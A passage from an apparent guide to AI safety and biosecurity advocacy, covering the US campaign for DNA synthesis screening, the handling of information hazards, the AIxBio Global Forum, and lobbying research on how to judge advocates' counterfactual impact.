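AI safety advocates often have to convince a government to create an office for their subject. Biosecurity already has offices in departments of health, defence, science and trade, and an advocate first has to find out which of them can act. The field is also older. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons, came into force in 1975. Many experts have worked in more than one part of the field. Jaime Yassif, the former head of NTI's biological programme, worked on global health security at the US health department during her years as a defence adviser, according to NTI. Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience trained in infectious disease epidemiology. Her policy work includes using the detection of genetic engineering to deter attacks, according to her profile from the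 Federation of American Scientists.

Biosecurity advocates write briefs, meet legislators' aides and draft bill text, much as AI safety advocates do. But they spend more time with the companies that a rule would cover, and they can't publish everything they know. Both differences are evident in the long campaign for synthesis screening.

### What screening asks of companies and customers

Researchers order synthetic DNA and RNA online or make them in their own laboratories with a benchtop synthesizer. They use this material to develop vaccines and drugs, among other things. It could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so screening is meant to ensure that only people with a legitimate use for risky sequences can get them.

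Jason Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that companies like his own, Ansa Biotechnologies, screen each DNA order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If they find a "sequence of concern", they look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it.

*Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a web page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), summarises the department's guidance, which also covers customers. Anyone who passes on a sequence of concern should verify that the recipient is legitimate, and everyone involved should keep a record of the transfer. Makers of benchtop machines should verify their buyers and have sequences checked before synthesis.

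### Why voluntary screening left gaps

In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups, rather than the government, took the first steps to prevent misuse. By the mid-2000s, these groups had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily.

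Some experts thought screening of DNA orders should stay voluntary. *Double-Edged DNA*, an early article in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology moves on. It recommended industry guidelines, with government policies to encourage companies to follow them. Synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop common safeguards. The US Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance the same year and received 22 responses, according to its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). With so few responses, one good comment could matter far more than in a consultation on AI today.

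The voluntary system was weak because companies could save money by not screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the cost of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening them stayed much the same, because a possible match takes up a highly paid employee's time. If screening costs an average of $10 an order, that is 2% of a $500 order but 10% of a $100 order, so a company that skips it gains a larger advantage as prices fall. Gammack calls the arrangement an honour system in which "one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work".

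Mandatory screening only partly addresses the early case for guidelines. It removes the incentive to skip screening, but a fixed rule can still become outdated, so advocates of a law usually ask for regular reviews as well.

### How screening became a condition of federal money

Gronvall proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that follow the guidelines. Screening would then help a company attract customers instead of losing them. President Biden's executive order on AI adopted this approach in October 2023. *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create*, a Science|Business news report, quotes the official explanation that funding conditions would create "powerful incentives". This fits Kingdon's model well, since the proposal had existed for years before worry about AI brought it to political attention.

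The White House science office, OSTP, published its framework for screening nucleic acid synthesis in April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from providers that followed the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security then wrote a compliance guide, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, which listed six key actions that providers had to take starting on April 26, 2025.

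Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework, which he wanted to strengthen. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, explains that the order asked OSTP to add enforcement and to plan for screening outside federally funded research. But the deadline for a new framework passed in the summer of 2025 without one.

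In July 2025, the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken companies' reasons to invest in screening. Companies still had no certainty in October 2026, when Ram complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that providers were about to face a harder test, based on what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, and that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

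The White House finally released its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes:

- Recipients of federal life science funding must buy from certified suppliers.
- The suppliers must verify customers, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
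- Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised.
- Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, presents this as the moment when a voluntary practice became compulsory. That is slightly misleading, because the 2024 framework already made screening a condition of funding. But the framework relied largely on companies' own statements that they complied, and the government will now test them. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that this was real progress. He also worried about NIST, which has a great deal to do before the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and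 is not guaranteed enough money to do it.

### Who can claim credit

Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that runs biosecurity programmes, welcomed the policy as a milestone for its own work. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) thank unnamed "champions inside and outside of government". Sentinel had published its DNA security strategy only in June 2026, more than a year after Trump ordered a new framework. The strategy could have influenced the policy's details or timing, but it cannot be why the government started work.

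Americans for Responsible Innovation has a slightly better case for having influenced the policy, because it sent its advice while officials were writing it. The group wanted the rules to apply to entire institutions, and the final policy comes close by punishing whole institutions for one researcher's violation. It also wanted the rules to cover all federal research funding related to synthesis, and the policy meets most of that request by covering life science funding. Congress has not acted on the group's request to put the rules into law. Even a close match would be weak evidence of influence, because several other groups wanted similar things and the public record does not show whose advice officials used.

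*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the policy's momentum to national security concerns in both parties, companies that want binding rules, and biosecurity incidents. This explanation is more convincing than crediting one organisation. It also helps explain how the idea survived a change of president, because supporters could present screening as AI policy to one administration and as research security to the next.

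### What Congress could still do

The November policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federal and private customers may choose to screen them all, but nothing requires it to. A future president can also rewrite the policy. Advocates therefore want a law that covers the whole American market.

Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the main bill in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening, create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, and have the government review which agencies hold which biosecurity powers. PolicyRisk's bill summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists maximum fines of $500,000 for individuals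 and $750,000 for organisations.

The table shows where the main measures stood at the start of December 2026. The dates for the two House bills come from the tracking sites PolicySoup and BillTrack50.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Makes screening a condition of federal life science funding | Issued November 5, 2026; full effect in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 (Cotton and Klobuchar) | Would require all providers to screen | Introduced January 29, 2026; sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
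| H.R. 10197 | Would improve the security of synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | Introduced August 31, 2026; sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 3029 | Would support the development of screening standards | Sent from the House to the Senate on July 21, 2026 |
| UK screening guidance | Advises providers and customers | Published October 2024; voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Would place legal duties on suppliers | Proposed December 2025; needs agreement from the Parliament and member states |

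H.R. 3029 advanced furthest because it would require the least. House leaders brought it up under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority and is normally used for uncontroversial bills. NTI wants the sponsors of the other two bills to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then has to start again, so advocates will have to find sponsors and committee time in a House and Senate under new leadership, although they already have most of the text.

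### Objections from companies and researchers

Gammack says screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. He thinks all of his competitors should bear the same burden. This may be easier for large companies to say, since they already have the staff and software, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the risks. She recommends expanding the American industry of independent screening services. A small company could then buy screening instead of building its own system. Free software would also help small companies.

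Researchers care more about delays and paperwork. Kevin Esvelt of MIT supports the November policy but told *Science* that it would create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Many of them also have to deal with a separate July 2026 White House policy on high-risk research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying that researchers, institutions and funders would be held accountable for evaluating and reporting risks.

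Sentinel replies that cheap and easy access for legitimate customers is one of its own goals for 2030. It wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, but it sets no figure for cost or delay, which makes the access goal harder to check. Researchers who worry about access could reasonably ask advocates to add one, such as a maximum time for clearing a routine order.

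Companies could also fear losing business abroad if other countries have looser rules. Hopkins thinks American rules might instead spread, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. That would protect American companies at home but do less for their exports, particularly since NTI wants providers to screen foreign customers too. Common international standards would reduce the disadvantage, and Hopkins recommends aligning American rules with them, but agreeing on them takes years.

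Gronvall's broader objection is that screening is only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccine research, hospital preparedness and other measures that help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. An advocate who works only on screening should be able to explain why an official should spend their next hour on it. One good reason is that screening is unusually close to completion, although this will be less true if Congress keeps postponing it.

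### What the main organisations did

NTI does what most people would call advocacy. It publishes specific requests to Congress, such as binding rules within a year of a law's passage and a review every two years, and it brings together experts from different countries. It also helped create IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which works directly with the synthesis industry.

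IBBIS gives providers a free, open-source screening tool. Giving away software is an unusual way to influence policy, but it is an effective answer to legislators who ask whether small companies could afford to comply. Tessa Alexanian spent several years building the tool and joined Sentinel in November 2026 to run its DNA security programme. Monrad and colleagues credit her with promoting the tool's use around the world, but she co-wrote their post, and it doesn't give the number of users.

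The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security combines academic research with public support for legislation. It endorsed the Cotton-Klobuchar bill the day after the senators announced it, and pointed out that many leading American companies already met the bill's standards (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026). Its compliance guide was a less visible contribution. Rules like these fail if laboratory managers can't work out how to follow them, and the November policy will now need a new guide.

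SecureBio supplies evidence about AI by testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, and has published a report on its pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With RAND, it also studied why AI models had not helped beginners in a 2025 laboratory experiment. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a news digest, summarises the finding that the models often gave incorrect advice. Because this finding weakens the case for alarming legislators, it makes SecureBio more credible when it does report a danger. Newer models may make fewer mistakes.

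The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises on policy in Britain. Rose has evaluated ways to govern DNA synthesis and AI tools for biology. A colleague, Richard Moulange, works mainly on the overlap between AI and biotechnology, and was also studying for a doctorate in biomedical machine learning, according to FAS's *Richard Moulange*. Without an adviser who knows both fields, a government would need two, and they might not understand each other.

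### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Biosecurity advocates have to consider information hazards whenever they write, because the most persuasive evidence for a rule is sometimes a description of how things could go wrong without it.

In AI policy, advocates usually want more disclosure. SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety plans, and the Future of Life Institute publishes grades for AI developers. A biosecurity group could not safely publish a similar ranking of DNA providers. One of Sentinel's goals for 2030 is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that policies and disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which providers might let an order through. An advocate can still show legislators how serious the problem is by publishing the share of providers that pass a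 test, without identifying the weak companies.

Advocates speaking in public usually need to explain only who the rules cover, what kind of harm they should prevent and what the government should do. A legislator can decide to vote for screening without knowing which organism worries the experts most. The risk of revealing dangerous details often arises when a communications adviser asks for a vivid example or a scientist answers a journalist's follow-up question too fully. The adviser and the scientist should agree beforehand on what the scientist will decline to discuss.

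Officials sometimes need more detail, particularly those who write technical standards. The advocate can then prepare two briefs, a public one and a restricted one for named people who need it for their work. Even the restricted brief should leave out anything the reader does not need to make a decision, because aides forward documents, agencies often publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, and the public can request federal agencies' records under the Freedom of Information Act. It is safer to explain a sensitive point in person, or to ask the agency how it wants to receive the material.

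If a draft mentions a specific weakness, connects published facts in a new way, or reports what an AI model can do in biology, the advocate should consult a biosecurity expert before circulating it. Someone without training in biology may not recognise which sentence is the problem. The expert should also see the slides and notes, which people tend to forget. Strategy consultants need to take the same care in workshops. In a premortem on a screening campaign, for example, they can ask staff to imagine that Congress did not pass the bill, but should not ask them to list ways to defeat screening.

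Researchers who find a weakness can follow a practice from computer security and tell the people who can fix it before making it public. Microsoft scientists who found a problem with screening software worked privately with its developers on a fix before publishing their results in *Science* in October 2025. IBBIS now reviews requests to see the sensitive material. NTI supports a similar approach, called managed access, for biological data that could help AI systems design dangerous pathogens.

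Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a claim, so an organisation could use it to exaggerate a danger or hide a weak argument. Too much caution can also leave legislators without the information they need to act. The organisation should therefore show a restricted claim to at least one qualified outsider who has no stake in the bill.

### Why AI and biosecurity groups now ask for the same thing

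In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make synthesis screening and recordkeeping mandatory. Other signatories included executives of DNA companies, the leaders of NTI, SecureBio and the Johns Hopkins centre, and several former defence officials. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, published the full text and the signatories' names in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

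The signatories argue that a lack of knowledge has helped keep bad actors from biological weapons, and that AI could weaken that barrier. They write that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities, but acknowledge that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed". Screening is attractive because, whatever a person has learned from a model, they still need physical material, and a provider can refuse to supply it.

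People who disagree about AI can still agree on screening. One signatory of the letter, Sayash Kapoor, co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and others run companies that expect AI to transform the world. The letter states that support "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Advocates of broader AI laws have rarely had such an easy basis for a coalition.

AI companies also have a self-interested reason to sign, because the law would mainly regulate others. Most of the cost would fall on DNA providers and their customers, while an AI developer could point to its signature when legislators asked what it was doing about biological weapons. The DNA companies support the letter too, so it is more than an attempt to shift the burden. Still, AI safety groups that join a biosecurity coalition, such as the one Future Matters runs, should make sure that screening does not become a substitute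 for testing the models themselves.

The letter also invites the states to adopt requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines. Gammack is more doubtful about state rules. He credits California for considering its own bill, AB 1864, but would prefer one national standard to a patchwork. AI companies make the same argument against laws like SB 53. Unlike them, Gammack wants Congress to regulate his industry, and he would accept a law like the Cotton-Klobuchar bill.

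### The AIxBio Global Forum

DNA orders and AI models both cross borders, so an American law can deal with only part of the problem. NTI set up the AIxBio Global Forum to work on the rest. After NTI published a report on AI and the life sciences in 2023, more than 25 experts met in Cambridge, England, where they supported the idea of a forum and, according to NTI, advised on how to structure it. The forum first met in 2024.

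NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists three aims for the forum: a shared understanding of the risks, practical tools to reduce them, and national and international rules. One working group deals with biological design tools, AI systems that help scientists design proteins and other biological components. Another anticipates new capabilities and studies how to assess them. Each group sends its work to the full forum, which can issue recommendations.

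The membership is broader than that of the American letter. It includes people from Google DeepMind, the DNA company Twist Bioscience and IBBIS, as well as researchers from Tianjin University, the Indian Institute of Science and a university in Jordan. A Chinese or Indian official may take a recommendation more seriously if a colleague from the same country helped write it. But a group this varied will tend to settle on general statements.

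In 2025, more than 35 experts signed a statement developed through the forum that called on governments, companies, scientists and funders to act. NTI has since published two horizon scans of new developments. The spring 2026 scan found steady, incremental progress in AI tools for biology and warned that the tools were advancing faster than the rules. These documents are useful to officials who need to understand the subject, but the forum does not yet list any law or binding standard that a country adopted because of its work.

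## How to tell whether the work made a difference

An advocate has made a difference if events turned out differently than they would have without her. Evaluators call this difference her counterfactual impact, and they can only estimate it. For example, Encode helped pass SB 53 in California, but nobody can observe whether the bill would have passed without Encode.

The effect of political work is unusually hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours points out that several groups may work on an issue at once and all claim part of the credit. For example, when OpenAI wanted to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a litigation nonprofit, helped organise a coalition letter about the safeguards this would remove. Legal Advocates and Encode also worked to brief the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who eventually imposed several controls.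 The briefings may have led to some of those controls, but the attorneys general had their own lawyers and might have imposed the same controls without either group.

Results also arrive late. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that many of its grantees' court victories and advocacy campaigns in 2025 took years of continuous work. A strategy consultant affects results less directly, since her advice matters only if the client follows it and would otherwise have done something worse.

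### Most attempts to change policy fail

Studies of lobbying often start from famous victories, which makes lobbyists look more powerful than they are. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues avoided this by randomly sampling the issues Washington lobbyists were working on. They drew organisations from federal disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years.

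Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues for the first two years, and on six in ten for all four. When policy changed within four years, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Lobbying went on for at least six years on 62 of the issues. Baumgartner and colleagues say in a synopsis of the book that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. This understates lobbyists' success, because the figure counts issues rather than campaigns, and on many issues somebody was lobbying to keep the policy as it was.

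It is common for an AI safety group to work on a bill for two years without getting it passed. A funder should not conclude much from one such failure or from a single victory.

The researchers also added up each side's lobbyists, spending, members and campaign contributions. The richer side won less often than most people would expect, mainly because the two sides were usually well matched, as powerful groups pushing for a change tended to face other powerful groups organising against it. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Richer challengers got a change on five of 12 of these issues, and richer defenders of existing policy kept it on six of the other seven. In a statistical model, challengers at the 20th percentile of relative resources had a 17% chance of some change within two years, compared with 32% at the 80th percentile. After four years, resources made no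 statistically significant difference to challengers' chances.

The Sunlight Foundation argued in *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) that a few entrenched groups at the top still get their way, even though total resources cancel out. Baumgartner and colleagues found little sign of this when they counted how many of *Fortune* magazine's 25 most powerful lobbies were on each side. But those lobbies opposed one another on 17 of the issues, which would hide some of their influence.

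The White House's position mattered more to policy outcomes than money did. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. These figures probably overstate presidents' power, since presidents may prefer fights they can win. Governors also seem to matter, as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 showed. Anyone evaluating the campaign for SB 53 should first ask what made Newsom willing to sign it, and then what each group contributed to that.

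### Help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be strange if they worked mainly by changing minds or buying votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as donated labour. A legislator who wants to influence a policy has to draft proposals, negotiate and recruit colleagues, but she cares about several issues and her staff have time for only a few. A group that supplies research, political intelligence and draft wording lets her do more on its issue without changing her opinions or goals.

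This theory also explains why legislators' offices welcome think tanks and charities that have no money or voters to offer. Hall and Deardorff support the theory with patterns other researchers had found, but they did not measure how much the help changes policy.

If advocates mainly help legislators who already agree with them, evaluators who count converted legislators will miss most of the effect. Scott Wiener, for example, already wanted an AI safety law when he worked with Encode on SB 53. To judge Encode's effect, an evaluator would need to find out what his office did with Encode's help that it could not have done alone or with someone else's help.

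### Access, contacts and expertise

Researchers can measure access to politicians more easily than influence over them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a randomised experiment run in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 congressional offices to request meetings with its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. It described them as "active political donors" in a randomly chosen third of the emails and as "concerned constituents" in the rest.

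A member of Congress or a chief of staff agreed to meet 12.5% of the groups described as donors (eight of 64 offices) but 2.4% of those described as constituents (three of 127). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The wording had much less effect on whether a group got a meeting with anyone at all (48% of donors and 43% of constituents did).

The experiment does not show that the donors had more influence. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several offices that eventually cosponsored it had never answered the emails. The result may also not hold elsewhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested American municipalities with freedom of information requests and found no evidence that donors got better access. But officials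 have less choice about answering a records request than about accepting a meeting, so the two results may not conflict.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied what clients pay lobbyists for, using data on about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to the politicians she gave campaign money to, and as an expert if she worked on a narrow range of issues. Lobbyists tended to follow their contacts to new issues. If a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, lobbyists connected to him became more likely to work on defence. Expertise also had value, because the experts among a politician's contacts were more likely than the others to come from the opposing party. Clients paid extra for both, but more consistently for connections.

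*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator had an immediate and lasting 24% drop in revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so clients had evidently been paying for access to the senator.

Fees show what clients value, which may differ from what changes a law. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a later review by Bombardini and Trebbi, still listed the effect of lobbying on government policy among the field's main unresolved problems.

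### What applies to a small nonprofit

Most of this research concerns professional lobbyists in Washington, and much of the data is about two decades old. Baumgartner and colleagues left lobbyists for hire out of their first round of interviews because they feared these lobbyists would not discuss clients' business, so the book contains little evidence about what an outside adviser contributes. The findings about campaign donors are also of limited use to an American charity, which is not allowed to support candidates.

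Small groups probably also need years, provoke opponents when they start to succeed, and depend heavily on whoever holds the veto. Most AI safety groups are also trying to change policy against richer opponents, which is the hardest position to be in. The record of citizen groups is more encouraging. On 16 issues where business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, business won nine times and the coalitions won seven.

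Hall and Deardorff's theory fits small nonprofits best, because a group without money can still offer drafting help and technical knowledge. The main lesson for them from the research on connections is that a well-connected former aide will probably be less useful once her old boss leaves office. A group of five that hires one such aide will also have fewer other contacts to fall back on than a lobbying firm.

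### Why fixed targets mislead

Funders often ask advocates for interim targets, such as a number of cosponsors or a first law in one state. Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former Senate policy director, argued against this in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). They compared the long American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which both had money, research, broad coalitions and years of preparation. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought luck might explain much of the difference.

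They mainly argue that an evaluator cannot map out the course of political progress in advance. An issue may stall for decades and then advance within weeks. Opponents also adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls used to demonstrate public support, but it became much less persuasive once everybody did it. A group that keeps to its original targets may therefore be doing worse than one that dropped them when circumstances changed.

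Victories can also be temporary. According to 80,000 Hours, a letter signed by more than 3,000 Google employees in 2018 stopped the company from using its AI for military targeting. An evaluator in 2019 would have recorded a success, but Google has since announced full cooperation with the US government on "all lawful purposes". Teles and Schmitt recommend using the longest practical time horizon. They also recommend judging all of a funder's grants together, because a few large successes may have to make up for many failures.

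They also recommend that funders judge advocates rather than individual campaigns. A good organisation notices political changes early, adapts to them, and has the trust of people who work on the same issue. To identify these organisations, a grant officer has to follow the politics closely for years, much as an intelligence analyst gets to know a country.

This is good advice for a funder with experienced staff. But a grant officer who relies on personal judgement can easily favour people she likes, and outsiders have no way to check her judgement. *Assessing Advocacy*, a later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers a partial remedy: nine conditions for rating a campaign, from effective champions to favourable timing. A high rating helps a funder choose where to spend money. It should also make the funder more cautious about crediting the group with a win, because favourable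 conditions make success more likely whoever runs the campaign.

### Testing a claim of influence

People's judgement is easier to trust when they record what they expect and then look for evidence against it. The invented California group from the chapter on consulting, which wants companies to report a loss of control over an AI system within a day, could do this.

The group should first write down its theory of change, which is the steps from its work to the result it wants, with the assumptions at each step. It then makes a prediction with a date and a probability, such as a 25% chance that the bill's author adds a 24-hour reporting duty by June 1.

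During the campaign, staff log each contact the same day, recording whom they met, what they asked for and what the other person promised. After each amendment, someone compares the new text with the old version and with the wording the group sent. If the new text and the group's wording both say "24 hours", this is weak evidence of influence, since many people would choose that period. The evidence is much stronger if the amendment contains an unusual phrase that appears in the group's draft but in no earlier version. The comparison should also list the provisions that were removed.

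Somebody from outside the group then interviews people who took part, including an opponent. The interviewer first asks what changed the text, and only then mentions the group. The answers may still overstate the group's influence, because an aide may be polite about people she expects to meet again and an opponent may blame a defeat on a powerful campaign. Teles and Schmitt add that groups tend to judge rivals too harshly and friends too generously.

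The evaluator next lists other possible explanations and the evidence each would have left. The aide may have written the duty herself. If her draft from before the first meeting already contains it, the group's claim fails. Or an AI incident in the news may have persuaded the bill's author, in which case similar bills probably also changed in states where nobody campaigned for the duty.

A group that caused the amendment still has to ask what would have happened without its work. If another organisation was about to send the same wording, the group may have brought the amendment forward by only a month. Past results can also correct overly optimistic forecasts. In Baumgartner and colleagues' model, challengers of existing policy had a 24% chance of some change within two years if the administration was not defending that policy, and 6% if it was. These figures describe Congress and federal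 agencies, but a group that gives its own bill a 70% chance should be able to explain why its estimate is so much higher.

A consultant can also do a quick test by asking the client to write down its preferred plan before the work starts. If the plan is the same afterwards, the advice probably made little difference to the client's choice of goal, though it may have improved how the client carried out the plan.

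### A worked estimate

In an invented example, a bill has a 30% chance of passing without a coalition's campaign and a 36% chance with it, so the coalition adds 6 percentage points. The client, one of the coalition's members, accounts for a quarter of that gain. The consultant accounts for a fifth of the client's share, or 0.3 percentage points.

6 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.3 percentage points

The consultant therefore raised the bill's chance of passing by 0.3 percentage points. The table shows how this result changes if the guesses are wrong.

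| Guess | Starting value | Result if the guess is halved | Result if the guess is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's gain | 6 points | 0.15 points | 0.6 points |
| Client's share of the gain | 1/4 | 0.15 points | 0.6 points |
| Consultant's share of the client's part | 1/5 | 0.15 points | 0.6 points |
| All three together | As above | 0.0375 points | 2.4 points |

The highest result is 64 times the lowest, although no single guess is wrong by more than a factor of two. The coalition's gain is the least reliable number because it is the difference between two other guesses. The gain falls by half if the bill's chance without the campaign was really 33%, and to zero if it was 36%.

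One day of consulting a week for four months costs about €11,000 at the rate in Future Matters' proposal to advise officials. Dividing this by the central estimate of 0.3% gives an average cost of about €3.7 million for each additional law the advice would produce. The lowest estimate in the table gives €29 million and the highest about €460,000. A donor who values the law at €10 million would therefore pay for the advice if they used the central estimate, but not if they used the lowest.

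Nobody could check these estimates by counting laws. A researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the coalition's effect, at the usual 5% significance level, would need to compare about 960 campaigns with such a coalition and 960 without one. She would need roughly 400,000 campaigns in each group to detect the consultant's effect. Evaluators of consultants therefore have to rely on drafts, logs and interviews.

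Dividing credit is also different from measuring counterfactual impact. Suppose a coalition of two members adds 6 points, and would have added nothing if either had stayed out. Each member has a counterfactual impact of 6 points, although together they added only 6. If another group was ready to replace one of them, that member's impact could be close to zero. Fixed shares of credit prevent the members from each claiming the whole result, but a donor considering whether to fund a consultant still needs to know what the client would do without her.

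### What is known about Future Matters' effect

In the progress update to donors, Gracey wrote that supporting advocacy organisations "turned out to be the more impactful route, we think", and that the work had helped clients reach and influence policymakers. The update gives no measure of outcomes for either claim, though its admission that the original plan failed makes the rest more believable.

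The update is reasonable evidence that Future Matters did the work and that clients used some of it. But Gracey does not say which campaign The Future Society would have chosen without Future Matters' help, whether any government office agreed to the proposed protocol for sharing news of incidents, or what resulted from AE Studio's meetings in Washington.

It is also unclear what the donation to the project paid for. Future Matters was already working with AE Studio when the donation arrived, almost two years before the update, and Gracey's account shows no withdrawal until about four months before the update. Other money probably paid for much of the listed work.

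Founders Pledge's later grant and AE Studio's renewed contract suggest that people who knew the work thought well of it. But clients are better judges of whether advice was clear and practical than of whether it changed a policy.

Self-reported evidence is common in AI policy. The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* draws on what grantees told the fund in April 2023 and concludes that all of them had significantly increased their capacity. This may well be true, but organisations that hope for another grant have a reason to report progress.

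Future Matters could improve the evidence at modest cost. Somebody independent could ask all of its clients, including the dissatisfied ones, what they changed because of the advice and what they would have done otherwise. Future Matters could also publish summaries of any client debriefs, leaving out confidential details. If it can't help every suitable organisation that asks for free advice, it could choose among them at random and, a year later, compare the plans of those it helped with the plans of those it didn't. The groups would be too small to reveal an effect on laws, but the comparison might show whether advice leads organisations to drop weak campaigns.

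### When advocacy does harm

Advocates can also make their goal less likely, and an estimate of impact should allow for this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a consultant recommends an aggressive message with a one in 20 chance of offending a committee chair. If offending the chair would cut the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, the average loss is 0.5 points, which is more than the benefit in the worked estimate.

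An organisation may record a meeting as a successful contact even if it went badly and made other groups lose access, so an evaluator has to ask those groups. 80,000 Hours warns that public quarrels within a movement can alienate potential allies, and that violence or lawbreaking in the movement's name is immoral and ineffective. But it also thinks too much caution does harm, because advocates may play down a serious danger or miss an opportunity.

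Polarisation is a particular worry because American voters do not yet firmly associate AI with either party. In a Washington Post poll that 80,000 Hours cites, 51% of voters trusted neither party on AI, 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% the Republicans. A campaign that makes AI safety look like one party's cause could lose the support of legislators from the other. Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that policy changed as often on partisan issues as on others is somewhat reassuring, but partisan victories may not last. Environmentalists welcomed a limit on mining facilities from President Clinton's Interior Department in 1997, and President George W. Bush's appointees later rescinded it.

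A small victory can also make a larger one harder to win. Teles and Schmitt argue that a modest law often lets politicians feel they have dealt with a problem and leaves the advocates who fought for it with no energy to continue. An early success may also alert opponents who had not been paying attention. Revanur, by contrast, thinks each law makes the next one easier.

An evaluator can look for signs that a first law is blocking stronger ones or leading to them. Opponents may cite it when they resist a stronger law, and its sponsors may go on to seek stronger rules. SB 53 has produced evidence of the first in OpenAI's lobbying over New York's bill, and of the second in Newsom's order of September 2026, although that summer's incidents were a major reason for the order.

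## How these roles fit into building the field

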